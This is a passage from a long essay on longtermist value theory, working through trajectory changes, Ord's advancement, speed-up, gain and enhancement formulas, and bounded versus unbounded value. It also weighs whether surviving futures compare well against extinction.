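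How many trajectory changes are exclusive, meaning that they don't count as changes in existential risk, depends on how much expected value an event must destroy to be an existential catastrophe. Suppose one project reduces the risk of extinction and adds 5 units of expected value. A second project adds 6 units by making a permanent 60 per cent fall in welfare less likely, and a third adds 2 units by doing the same for a permanent 10 per cent fall. If the threshold is 90 per cent of expected value, only the first project reduces existential risk, and exclusive trajectory changes are worth 8 units against 5. If it is 50 per cent, the second project also reduces existential risk, and existential risk reduction is worth 11 units against 2. Two people who use different thresholds could therefore agree on the value of every project and still disagree about whether exclusive trajectory changes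 matter more than existential risk reduction.

Some writers avoid the threshold by using survival as the dividing line. They contrast trajectory changes with whatever keeps civilisation going, so even the worst permanent tyranny counts as a trajectory change, because humanity survives it. This makes classification easier, but it puts slightly disappointing futures in the same category as permanently terrible ones.

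### Significance, persistence and contingency

Whatever counts as a trajectory change, its value depends on how much better or worse it makes things, how long it lasts and whether it would have happened anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn these into quantities that can be multiplied together. They start with a feature of the world that contributes value, which could be anything from a headache to the existence of civilisation, and an event that affects it. V is the total value the feature contributes if the event occurs, and T is how long the feature then lasts. ΔV and ΔT are the differences the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened without it. The definitions are:

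significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

When we multiply the three, ΔT and T cancel and leave ΔV, the value the event adds. Suppose people will use electric light for 1,000 years, and one inventor made it available five years earlier than it would otherwise have been. Its persistence is 1,000 years and its contingency is 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent, so the inventor gets credit for five years of electric light. If nobody else would ever have invented it, the contingency would be 100 per cent and the inventor would get credit for all 1,000 years.

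MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which a feature's value grows over four periods. When present, the feature contributes 1 unit in the first period, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. Without the event, it would be present only in the second and third periods, for a total of 6 units. With the event, it is present in all four, for a total of 15. Persistence is therefore 4 periods, and contingency is one half because the event adds two of the four. Significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and 8 units contributed in the two added periods. Multiplying the three gives 4.5 × 4 × ½ = 9, the difference between 15 and 6.

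The significance of 4.5 is slightly awkward because it is neither the feature's average value per period with the event (3.75) nor its average without it (3). Calculating it also requires knowing what would have happened without the event, which one might have expected only contingency to require. MacAskill and colleagues therefore offer an alternative in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. In the example, significance becomes 3.75 and contingency 9/15, or 0.6, and the product is again 9. The two versions agree if the feature contributes the same value in every period and the event doesn't alter that value.

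The alternative is often more useful for assessing the quality of the future. Suppose an event makes civilisation 30 per cent better without changing how long it lasts. If civilisation is the feature, ΔT is zero, and the original definition of significance involves dividing by zero. The alternative gives a contingency of 0.3/1.3, or about 23 per cent. The original version works if we choose a narrower feature, such as the fairer institutions behind the improvement, because the event does change how long those institutions exist. Using the framework therefore requires some care in choosing the feature.

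When a change's effects are uncertain, multiplying its average yearly value by its average duration can give the wrong expected value. Suppose a new social norm, which would never have arisen otherwise, is equally likely to last 10 years and add 1 unit a year, or to last 1,000 years and add 5 units a year. Its expected value is half of 10 plus half of 5,000, or 2,505 units. But its average yearly value across the two cases is 3 units and its average duration is 505 years, and multiplying those gives only 1,515. This figure is too low because the norm adds more value each year in the case where it lasts longer. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by using expected values in their definitions. They define significance as the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration, so multiplying significance by the change in expected duration gives the correct change in expected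 value.

### Four ways to move a curve

Beckstead describes a trajectory as a collection of graphs, while Ord uses a single curve, v(t), for the value humanity produces at each moment. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, so the area between an old curve and a new one is the value of changing from one to the other. Bringing everything forward by a year also moves the curve, so Ord's framework covers what Beckstead calls speeding up as well as changes in where humanity ends up.

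Usually we would have to know the shape of the whole curve to calculate such an area, and nobody does. Ord therefore studies four idealised changes whose value depends on only a few numbers:

- An advancement slides the curve to the left, so that humanity reaches each point some years earlier.
- A speed-up squeezes the curve horizontally, so that humanity reaches every later point in, say, 1 per cent less time.
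- A gain lifts the curve by the same amount at every moment.
- An enhancement multiplies its height by the same factor at every moment.

Each has an opposite, and Ord calls these delays, slow-downs, losses and diminutions. If we value a species for as long as it exists, the destruction of Beckstead's dolphins is a loss. The future in which every moment is 30 per cent better is an enhancement by a factor of 1.3.

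### What an advancement is worth

Suppose that a burst of progress in science, technology, institutions and morals leaves humanity d years ahead of where it would have been, and that humanity still ends at the same date τ. We can divide the area under the original curve into a thin slice A, covering the next d years, and the remainder B. Had humanity lasted d years longer on its original course, there would have been another thin slice, C, just after τ. The value of the original future is A + B. The advanced future skips A, runs through B sooner and has time for C before the end, so its value is B + C. The advancement adds

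(B + C) − (A + B) = C − A

If d is short, each slice is nearly a rectangle. A has a width of d and a height of v(0), the value humanity produces per year now. C has the same width and a height of v(τ), the value per year at the end. The advancement is therefore worth approximately

(v(τ) − v(0)) × d

Under this approximation, the value of an advancement doesn't depend on the shape of the curve between now and the end, or on how long humanity lasts. If humanity now produces 1 unit of value a year and will produce 10 a year at the end, a one-year advancement is worth 9 units, whether the end comes in a million years or a billion. The advancement in effect exchanges a year like the present one for an extra year at the end. The approximation is good for any advancement we could hope to achieve. If value changes by less than 5 per cent a year, the estimate of each slice is within 5 per cent for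 advancements of up to a year.

The result is different if humanity also ends d years sooner. The advanced future then skips A and stops before C, so its value is B. The loss from advancement is A, or about v(0) × d, which is 1 unit in the example. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer good song.

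An end date is exogenous if progress does not affect it and endogenous if it does. The death of the Sun, an asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption would happen at the same time regardless of progress. Nuclear war, exhausted resources or the slow accumulation of bureaucracy and decadence might come sooner if progress were faster. In the simplest endogenous case, some future technology inevitably destroys humanity soon after its discovery, and faster progress brings the discovery forward. The same distinction applies to a permanent tyranny that lowers the quality of life below today's level, depending on whether progress changes the date it begins.

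Ord does not claim that progress is bad, and he describes himself as an advocate for it. His complaint is that evidence about how much progress has improved people's lives doesn't settle whether more of it, sooner, would be good. Economic models often hide the difficulty by assuming an infinite future, in which there is always more curve to pull forward. One escape is to consider the odds. With the same numbers, suppose there is a probability p that the end date is fixed. The expected value of a one-year advancement is

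p × 9 − (1 − p) × 1 = 10p − 1

This is positive if p is above 10 per cent. Ord mentions the 10 per cent figure in a note and thinks it is a promising way to save the case for progress. The figure depends on the assumption that the last years of humanity will be much better than the present. If they were only twice as good, p would have to be above 50 per cent.

Faster progress might also spare us some risk. If every year at our present stage of development carries a risk of extinction, passing through the stage a year faster could remove one year of that risk. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and the expected value of everything after this year, if humanity survives it, equals a million years like the present. Skipping the year saves 1/10,000 of that value, or 100 years' worth, and loses one year. Beckstead made a similar calculation, supposing a 1 per cent chance of war between major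 nuclear powers in the next hundred years, a 1 per cent chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that such a war causes extinction. Making a century's progress in 99 years would cut the risk of war by a hundredth, and so the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. With an expected future of 10 billion years, that is worth 100 years.

Beckstead acknowledged that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years instead, because progress also creates dangers. Ord is more doubtful about the benefit. The fossil record suggests that the natural risk of extinction is less than 1 in 1,000 per century, so progress can do little to reduce it, and progress seems to be introducing larger risks of our own making. Beckstead and Ord agree, in effect, that the direct value of faster progress is small compared with any effect on whether humanity survives.

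Real progress is never uniform, and advancing some parts of it relative to others, which Ord calls differential progress, could change the curve much more than advancing everything together. If advancing everything together is bad but advancing moral understanding or institutions is good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. Ord accepts the uncomfortable implication that delaying some technological or economic progress might be better. Changing the order of developments can lead to a different future rather than the same one sooner, so it can be a trajectory change in Beckstead's terms.

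Advancements can also be temporary. If humanity gets d years ahead but falls back onto its original schedule at a later date, the advancement is worth about d times the value per year at that date minus the value per year now. This value doesn't depend on whether the date of humanity's end also shifts, because the advancement is over by then. A temporary advancement does the most good if it lasts until value per year peaks and then disappears. Bostrom's argument about delays in settling space concerned an advancement of this kind, because reaching other galaxies sooner would not change when the stars burn out.

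### Speed-ups, gains and enhancements

With a 1 per cent speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. If the end date is fixed, humanity completes its original course slightly early and spends the remaining time at roughly its final level of value. The speed-up is then worthwhile if that final level is above the average for the whole future. If the end date also comes earlier, humanity passes through the same levels but spends less time at each, which makes things worse unless the future was bad overall.

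True speed-ups may be rare. The agricultural revolution hastened almost everything that followed, but farming arose independently in at least five places, so starting it earlier in one of them probably only advanced progress. Historians disagree more about whether the industrial revolution would have happened at all if it hadn't begun as it did. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, and Ord thinks it may mainly have sped up progress.

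It is easier to calculate the value of a gain than to find an example of one. Most improvements to human life are closer to enhancements, because they help more people as the population grows and so become more valuable. Saving an ecosystem or a work of art from permanent destruction would be a clearer case of a gain, if the value of the thing saved is proportional to how long it lasts. A lasting improvement to everybody's life on Earth would also be a gain, even if many more people eventually lived elsewhere and got nothing from it. A scientific discovery usually would not be a gain, because somebody else would have made it later.

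Enhancements could come from better health, fairer social structures or a better understanding of morality. Ord thinks they face the same difficulty, that future people might make the improvement anyway. He regards values that later become locked in as among the best candidates.

The table gives Ord's formulas in simplified notation, where d is the number of years advanced, s the factor by which progress speeds up, g the size of a gain, and m the factor by which an enhancement multiplies value. The examples assume a million-year future that begins at 1 unit of value a year, averages 8 and ends at 10.

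| Change | New value at time t | Value added | Example | Units added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, end date fixed | v(t + d) | (v(τ) − v(0)) × d | 1 year | 9 |
| Advancement, end date moves | v(t + d) | −v(0) × d | 1 year | −1 |
| Speed-up, end date fixed | v(s × t) | (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/s) × τ | 1 per cent | about 19,800 |
| Speed-up, end date moves | v(s × t) | −v̄ × (1 − 1/s) × τ | 1 per cent | about −79,200 |
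| Gain | v(t) + g | g × τ | 0.1 units a year | 100,000 |
| Enhancement | m × v(t) | (m − 1) × v̄ × τ | 1 per cent | 80,000 |

The last column is not a ranking, because some of the examples would be harder to achieve than others. A gain of 0.1 units a year, for example, would be a tenth of everything of value that humanity now produces. The formulas show how the value of each change depends on the future we expect. If humanity lasts a thousand times longer at the same heights, gains and enhancements become a thousand times more valuable, while the value of an advancement stays the same. If the future reaches greater heights, enhancements and advancements with a fixed end date become more valuable, but a gain of a given size is worth the same.

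Ord classes speed-ups with enhancements because the formulas for both contain duration and height. With a fixed end date, however, whether the two belong together depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose value climbs for 10,000 years and then stays level until humanity ends. A 1 per cent speed-up brings the plateau forward by about 100 years, and after that there is nothing left to speed up. A longer plateau adds nothing to the value of the speed-up, because the average gets closer to the final level as the duration τ grows. The speed-up is therefore worth no more than an advancement of moderate size.

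An exponential curve would favour advancements instead. If value per year grew by 2 per cent annually for ever, reaching every point a year sooner would make each later moment 2 per cent better, as an enhancement would. Ord doubts that value could grow this way for very long. The resources of a civilisation spreading through space in every direction would grow roughly as the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run.

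We can compare changes measured in years with changes measured in units of value by expressing each as a percentage. With a fixed end date, an advancement beats a gain if d is a larger share of humanity's lifespan than g is of the gap between present and final value. An enhancement beats a gain if m − 1 is larger than g/v̄. The duration of the future cancels out of this second comparison, so we can choose between an enhancement and a gain without knowing how long humanity will last.

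### From 80 to 81 per cent

To compare these changes with survival, Ord supposes that humanity faces a single existential risk in the near future, after which the curve continues as before if all goes well. Catastrophe leaves nothing of value. If the chance of avoiding it is 80 per cent and we raise this to 81, we multiply the expected value of the future by

81/80 = 1.0125

If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the surviving future is worth 100 units, the expected value is 80. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point increases this to 0.81 × 100, or 81. A permanent enhancement of 1.25 per cent, with the risk unchanged, gives the same result, since 0.80 × 101.25 is also 81. The value of reducing existential risk therefore scales with both the height and the duration of the future, as the value of an enhancement does, and the choice between them depends on which raises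 expected value by the larger factor.

A percentage point increase in the chance of survival is worth more, relative to an enhancement, when survival is less likely, because an enhancement has no value if humanity doesn't survive. Going from 50 to 51 per cent is as good as a 2 per cent enhancement, whereas going from 98 to 99 per cent is only about as good as a 1.02 per cent enhancement.

Advancements compare poorly with improvements in humanity's chance of survival. If humanity lasts a million years and spends most of them on a high plateau of value, advancing everything by a year is worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable. For an advancement to be the better option, the value at the end of humanity's future would have to be far above the average, or the advancement would have to last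 just long enough to reach a very high and narrow peak.

Assuming that catastrophe leaves nothing causes only a small error if catastrophe is defined strictly. If a tenth of the value remained, the extra percentage point would add 0.9 units instead of 1. The error is larger with a looser threshold. A tyranny that destroyed 60 per cent of the value would leave 40 units, so making it one percentage point less likely would add only 0.6.

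The equivalence also depends on the surviving future being better than extinction. Multiplying a negative value by 1.0125 makes it worse, so if the average v̄ were below zero, both an enhancement and a better chance of survival would do harm. A gain would still do good, because it raises the curve even when the curve is below zero. Someone who fears a bad future therefore has reason to look for improvements that act like gains, such as removing a fixed amount of suffering.

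### Limits of the framework

Ord's formulas require value to be at least roughly quantitative and to add up over time, so that we can assign each contribution to a date. Several competing views about population fit these requirements. They include the total view, the critical-level view, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, and a version of the average view that adds up the average welfare at each moment. Views that average welfare over everyone who ever lives do not fit, nor do views on which extra people matter less the more people there have already been.

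Ord considers only small, or marginal, changes. This restriction does not affect the arithmetic for a gain or an enhancement, but the formula for an advancement treats two slices of the curve as rectangles, and wide slices may not be close to rectangular. If value per year starts at one unit and doubles over the next century, a hundred-year advancement skips about 144 units, while the rectangle contains 100. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were far too large for these approximations.

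A more serious gap is that, apart from the single near-term risk, Ord leaves out uncertainty. He compares one definite future with another, although nobody knows how high the curve will be or when it will end. For an enhancement, we can replace v̄ × τ with the expected value of the whole future. We can't multiply an expected height by an expected duration, for the same reason that the shortcut fails in the social norm example. If civilisations that treat people well also tend to last longer, the product will be too low. A fuller treatment, which Ord leaves for later work, would give each trajectory a curve showing its risk of ending at each date. He avoids infinite totals by considering only finite futures, but their expected value can still be infinite. For example, if the probability of lasting beyond time t falls only in proportion to 1/t, humanity is certain to end but its expected duration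 is infinite.

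## The scale from the worst future to the best, compared with extinction

To weigh many uncertain futures together, Moorhouse and MacAskill put them on a single scale with two fixed points. Near-term extinction keeps its usual value of 0, and a best feasible future has a value of 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, given a well-informed view of the odds, not the best that physics allows. A future worth more than 0.9 is near-best, and one worth more than 0.5 is "mostly-great".

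Gambles against extinction again locate everything else. A future is worth 0.3 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. For a future worse than extinction, extinction becomes the safe option. Suppose you would be indifferent between certain extinction and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 25 per cent chance of some hell. If the hell is worth x, then

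0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × x = 0

and x is −3. The worst feasible future need not sit at −1, as a mirror image of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill try out −1 for some axiologies and −10,000 for another.

To use the scale, you have to be able to rank any two gambles, and your rankings have to be consistent. Someone who sees no way to compare a world of great art with a world of great kindness can't assign both a number on the scale.

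The top of the scale also depends on what we know. If astronomers discovered that humanity could reach ten times as many galaxies, the best feasible future might be much better than we had thought. Every other future would then have a smaller fraction of the best one's value, even though those futures would be no worse than before.

### Extinction as a nearly fixed point

Extinction is close to binary. If it happens soon, the value of the future is about 0, whatever the cause. A future in which humanity survives can fall anywhere on the scale. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought gives the example of a dictator whose regime nobody can ever remove. Society could end up close to the worst feasible future if he wanted to maximise what is bad, close to the best if he wanted to maximise what is good, or anywhere in between.

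Extinction is nearly but not completely binary, partly because its date matters. On a scale that runs up to a trillion-year future, dying out in 50 years has almost the same value as dying out in 500, but dying out halfway through the best feasible future could have a value of about 0.5.

In *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), Forethought considers a pandemic that kills every human but spares other animals. It thinks another species would more likely than not evolve intelligence and build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Human extinction would then be a long interruption to intelligent life from Earth rather than its end. Forethought also puts the odds at about even that aliens would settle the part of the universe that we left empty.

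Aliens affect the whole scale, because Forethought measures value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Suppose that, ignoring aliens, we expect a future worth 0.1. Suppose also that in our absence aliens would use half of the resources we would have used, that we would split any contested resources with them evenly, and that they would do as much good with their share as we would. Our presence then prevents aliens from producing 0.025 of value, so we add only 0.075. The same 0.025 must be subtracted from the best feasible future, which adds 0.975 instead of 1. Our expected future therefore falls from 10 per cent of the best to about 7.7 per cent.

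If aliens exist, a future can be worse than extinction without containing any suffering. If unfeeling machines replaced humanity and spread through space, they might displace aliens who would otherwise have filled it with good lives.

### Survival multiplied by quality

MacAskill's *Better Futures* series uses a model with two quantities. S, for Surviving, is the probability that humanity gets through this century without entering a state that more or less guarantees a future worth about 0. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity does get through. The expected value of the future is

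S × F + (1 − S) × (value if humanity does not survive)

Since the value in the last bracket is about 0, the total is approximately S × F.

Humanity could survive this century but not a later one. Forethought defines F as the expected value if humanity also survives those later centuries, and assumes that nothing we do now affects the probability that it will. That probability then multiplies the value of every option equally, so we can ignore it when ranking them. The assumption would fail for a reform that improved people's lives and also made civilisation permanently safer.

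"About 0" means between −0.001 and 0.001, so a permanent dictatorship worth 0.05 counts as survival in this model, although most of the definitions that philosophers have proposed would class its rise as an existential catastrophe. A permanent hell counts as survival too, and MacAskill places s-risks, which are risks of astronomical amounts of suffering, under Flourishing. F is therefore an average over tyrannies, hells, disappointments and eutopias, and S is higher than the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe in most senses of the term.

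MacAskill thinks that S, the probability of survival, is above 0.8 and that F, the expected value of the future if we survive, is below 0.1, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the future has an expected value of 0.08. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. That is 36 times as much as making survival certain, which would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. If F is 0.9 instead, the expected value starts at 0.72, and certain survival would add more than perfect quality: 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, compared with 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08.

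Perfect quality adds S − SF and certain survival adds F − SF, so perfect quality adds more whenever F is lower than S. These figures measure how much value is at stake, not how far anyone could move S or F.

The figure of 0.02 also assumes that the futures we save would be as good as those that would have survived anyway. Forethought gives an example in which they are much worse. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent and the surviving future is worth 0.19. If it is badly run, the risk is 38 per cent and the surviving future is worth 0.01. The overall risk is 20 per cent, but 95 per cent of that risk comes from the badly run world, so the futures we would save by eliminating it are worth only 0.019 on average. Guaranteeing survival would therefore add about 0.004. Forethought also describes the opposite correlation.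 If much more efficient algorithms are possible, an AI takeover is more likely, but a civilisation that survived could also do more good with its computers.

### Limits set by physics and limits set by values

Whether F is closer to 0.1 or 0.9 depends partly on how much better a future becomes as it gets bigger. Physics limits how big and how varied any future can be, since humanity could reach only about 20 billion galaxies, containing roughly 10²² star systems, and the matter in them can be arranged in only a limited number of ways. So there is a most valuable achievable future even for someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are always twice as good. But this limit isn't part of their axiology, and it would rise if it turned out that we could reach more of the universe.

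People who accept an axiological limit think value levels off however many resources humanity has. Whether they are right makes an enormous difference to how any future that stays small compares with the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. If value has a low enough ceiling, the same society could be nearly as good as the best.

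Moorhouse and MacAskill test these ideas on a future they call Common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

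Forethought uses a gamble to show how good Common-sense utopia seems. Intuitively, no future is so wonderful that we should give up a guarantee of Common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that better future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, anyone who agrees must value Common-sense utopia at more than 0.001, but that minimum is far below near-best. To place it at 0.9, you would have to turn down any gamble that offered less than a 90 per cent chance of the best feasible future and otherwise led to extinction. Many people who refuse the first gamble might hesitate to turn down all of these.

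### Value with a ceiling

Forethought writes the bounded version of the total view as

V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here each w is one individual's welfare, and f is a function that always increases with total welfare but never exceeds some upper limit. A simple example for positive totals is f(W) = W/(W + k), where W is total welfare and k is the amount of welfare at which f reaches half its limit. If Common-sense utopia contains 4k of welfare, it is worth 4/5, or 0.8. Ten such utopias would be worth 40/41, about 0.98, and a universe full of them would be worth almost exactly 1.

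On this view, many kinds of large, happy futures are close to the best. F could then be around 0.9, and most of the value at stake would depend on whether humanity survives. A low ceiling is therefore one of the arguments for Dichotomy, the claim that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. But the argument applies only to futures with plenty of welfare. A small population living at subsistence level forever might stay low on the curve.

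A ceiling on value also keeps people from having to accept some extreme gambles. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximises expected winnings should pay any finite price to play. If value cannot exceed 1, giving up 0.01 of value for less than a 1 per cent chance of any outcome, however good, is never worthwhile.

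Forethought objects that the ceiling has to lie within a fairly small range. It must be low enough for most surviving futures to get close to it, but high enough that we are not already close, or survival would add little. Common-sense utopia would contain about 10¹⁸ lives if it lasted a billion years and people lived for a century. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far. If all these lives are equally good and value follows the curve above, the utopia gets nine-tenths of the way to the ceiling only if k is below about 10¹⁷ lives' worth of welfare, and past people have got less than a tenth of the way only if k is above about 10¹².

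The range spans a factor of 100,000, but Bostrom estimates that humanity could support 10³² lives in space, so most of the places one might put the ceiling are outside the range. Someone who sets the ceiling to fit the ordinary judgements that today's world is far from ideal and that Common-sense utopia is superb will put it inside the range, but has no independent reason to put it there.

### Ancient Egyptians and aliens

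An axiology is separable if we can ignore everyone whose life will be the same whichever option we choose. The bounded total view is separable for choices between outcomes that are certain, because f always rises with total welfare and adding the same background population to both options never changes which has the higher total.

The view fails the test when there is risk. Let k be 1, and compare adding one unit of welfare for certain with a 50 per cent chance of adding three units. If nobody else exists, the certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. If the universe already contains nine units, the certain option brings the total value to 10/11, or about 0.909. The gamble gives an even chance of 12/13 or 9/10, which averages about 0.912, so the gamble is now better. The view therefore implies that whether we should take a risk with humanity's future depends on how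 well the ancient Egyptians lived and how many happy aliens there are, which Forethought finds absurd.

A large background population also makes the ceiling less important. On the total view, adding three units of welfare is three times as much of an improvement as adding one. On the bounded view with k at 1, it is only 1.5 times as much if the universe is otherwise empty, but about 2.5 times as much if the universe already contains nine units, and 2.99 times as much if it contains 999. The ratio approaches three because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. If the rest of the universe contains far more welfare than humanity could ever create, someone who accepts a ceiling should treat twice as much welfare as twice as good, at least within the range that we can affect. Common-sense utopia would again be a minute fraction of what humanity could achieve, and F would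 again be low.

Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas prove related results in the 2024 version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, including one about variable-value views, on which extra people matter less as the population grows. As the background population gets larger, these views and the average view converge with a sum in which each life counts for its welfare minus the background average.

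Tarsney and Thomas show how much the background population could matter to the value of survival. They suppose that 10¹⁰ people are alive today with an average welfare of 1, that 10¹⁷ people with an average welfare of 2 will live later if there is no existential catastrophe, and that the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent. If there is no background population, the average view implies that each person today should give up two-billionths of a unit of welfare to cut that risk by one in a billion. The figure rises to four-millionths of a unit with 10¹³ background lives averaging zero welfare, and to a fiftieth of a unit with 10²⁰, almost the same as on the view that adds up welfare.

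Tarsney and Thomas's deliberately low estimate is that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. The whole universe is at least 100 times larger than the part we can reach, so if civilisations are common, at least 99 per cent of them are beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas are confident that the background population, meaning everyone our choices cannot affect, is much larger than the present human population. They are much less confident that it is larger than humanity's entire potential future, because that depends on whether alien civilisations are common.

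These numbers make the argument look stronger than it is for the bounded total view, because the curve f depends on total welfare. Tarsney and Thomas think that the average welfare of wild animals is probably close to zero and may be negative. An immense number of lives near zero could add up to little total welfare, leaving us on the curved part of f. The case for treating value as nearly linear therefore depends mainly on the welfare of aliens, and assumes that the good and bad in their lives don't roughly cancel out.

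### Happiness and suffering in the same future

Most large futures would contain some suffering. Someone who thinks value is bounded has to decide whether to subtract suffering from happiness before applying f, or to apply f to each separately. Suppose one future contains ten units of good and one of bad, and another contains five of good and none of bad. If we subtract first and let k be 1, the larger future is better, with a value of 9/10 against 5/6. If we apply f separately, the larger future is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and the smaller one, still worth 5/6, is much better.

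Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is more natural to treat goods and bads separately, but doing so makes near-best futures very hard to reach. Suppose a common-sense utopia in one star system gets us more than halfway to the limit on good, and the same amount of misery gets us equally far towards the limit on bad. A civilisation that filled all 10²² star systems with happiness, except for one full of misery, would then be worth less than 0.5.

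Subtracting first avoids this problem but leads to another. If a future contains a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of misery that exactly cancel out, its total value is zero, so it is no better than extinction. Adding a single Common-sense utopia around one star would then make the whole future mostly great. It is hard to believe that one solar system could make so much difference.

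### Futures worse than extinction

If there is a limit to how good the future can be, there might also be a limit to how bad it can be. Forethought argues against a limit on badness by imagining a future called Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings whose long lives consist of excruciating suffering. Suppose this future is coming, and somebody could build a technology that might prevent it. With probability p, the technology ends civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins. Otherwise, it makes Infernotopia ten times as large.

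If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, building the technology is better only if 10 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p, the chance of escape, must be above 0.9. (Forethought's text gives the condition as p below 0.1, but 0.1 is the limit on the chance of the larger hell.) If instead there is a floor at −1 and Infernotopia is at −0.95, the larger hell can be no worse than −1, so building the technology is better whenever p is above about 0.05. Someone who believed this would accept a 94 per cent chance of ten times as much torment for a 6 per cent chance of escape. That looks badly wrong, which suggests that if there is a floor, Infernotopia is far above it.

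If the scale has no floor, terrible futures can outweigh all the good ones when F is averaged. Suppose that survival gives us a 99 per cent chance of a future worth 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of one worth −20. F is then 0.099 − 0.2, or about −0.1, even though things will almost certainly go fairly well. Raising S from 0.8 to 1 would lower the expected value of the future from about −0.08 to −0.1. But eliminating the terrible outcome would raise F to 0.1 and make survival good in expectation. The *Better Futures* model assumes that F is positive.

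If value has a low ceiling and no floor, F can easily be negative. Suppose Common-sense utopia is near the ceiling, and one solar system of Infernotopia is about as bad as that utopia is good. If badness grows in proportion to scale, an Infernotopia that filled every star system we could reach would be about 10²² times as bad. A probability of about one in 10²² of that outcome would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, however likely the good futures were. Forethought concludes that a ceiling on value is a poor defence of Maxipok, since survival itself might be undesirable on the resulting view.

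Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how differently three utilitarian views could place the same futures on the scale:

| Future | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If you gave each view a probability of one third and averaged the numbers, Common-sense utopia would be worth about 0.53 and the worst feasible future about −3,334. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out what that would have implied around the 1920s, when astronomers began to discover that the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. If we always set the best feasible future at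 1, people should have responded by giving the view with no ceiling less than a billionth of its former weight in choices whose effects they already knew. It seems absurd that a larger universe would make that view matter less.

### Replies on behalf of a ceiling

A defender can accept a floor but place it very deep. If the worst feasible future is worth −10,000 and every other surviving future is worth 0.8, survival is good in expectation as long as the chance of the worst is below about 1 in 12,500. People can at least argue about a probability of that size, whereas nobody could show that a risk is smaller than one in 10²². A deep floor still has the odd consequence that making a hell much larger would make it hardly any worse if it were already close to the floor. But a person who accepts no floor lets a minuscule chance of hell outweigh everything else, which is the sort of reasoning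 that a ceiling was supposed to prevent.

Defenders can also avoid the problems posed by aliens and ancient Egyptians by applying f only to the difference that humanity makes. The number of aliens then can't make f closer to linear over that difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that near-best futures are easy to reach on a view of this kind if the ceiling is low and we subtract suffering from happiness before applying f. They regard it as a small part of the range of possible views and object that it violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

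For example, let k be 1 again, and suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain no welfare or two units. A steady policy adds one unit either way, so the universe ends up with one unit or three. A conditional policy adds three units if the rest of the universe contains no welfare and nothing otherwise, so the universe ends up with three units or two. An even chance of two or three is plainly better than an even chance of one or three. But someone who applies f to humanity's contribution will value the steady policy at 0.5 and the conditional one at only 0.375, and so will choose the worse prospect for the universe.

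Tarsney and Thomas criticise a similar proposal to ignore everyone outside the part of the universe we can affect. They think it abandons the appealing idea that we should make the world as a whole better. They also show that if two people with the same values combine it with the average view and act at different times, they can bring about a result that both consider worse than another they could have had. A defender might answer that caring specially about what we ourselves bring about is a familiar part of morality, and that some inconsistency is tolerable.

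Rejecting a ceiling on value also creates a difficulty. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of Common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who doubt that value has a low ceiling, admit that this can seem fanatical. One could avoid this conclusion by keeping value unbounded and ignoring very small probabilities. But the scale assigns values by weighing outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, so anyone who does this can no longer rely on it to measure how good those futures are.

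## Whether surviving futures cluster near the top or the bottom

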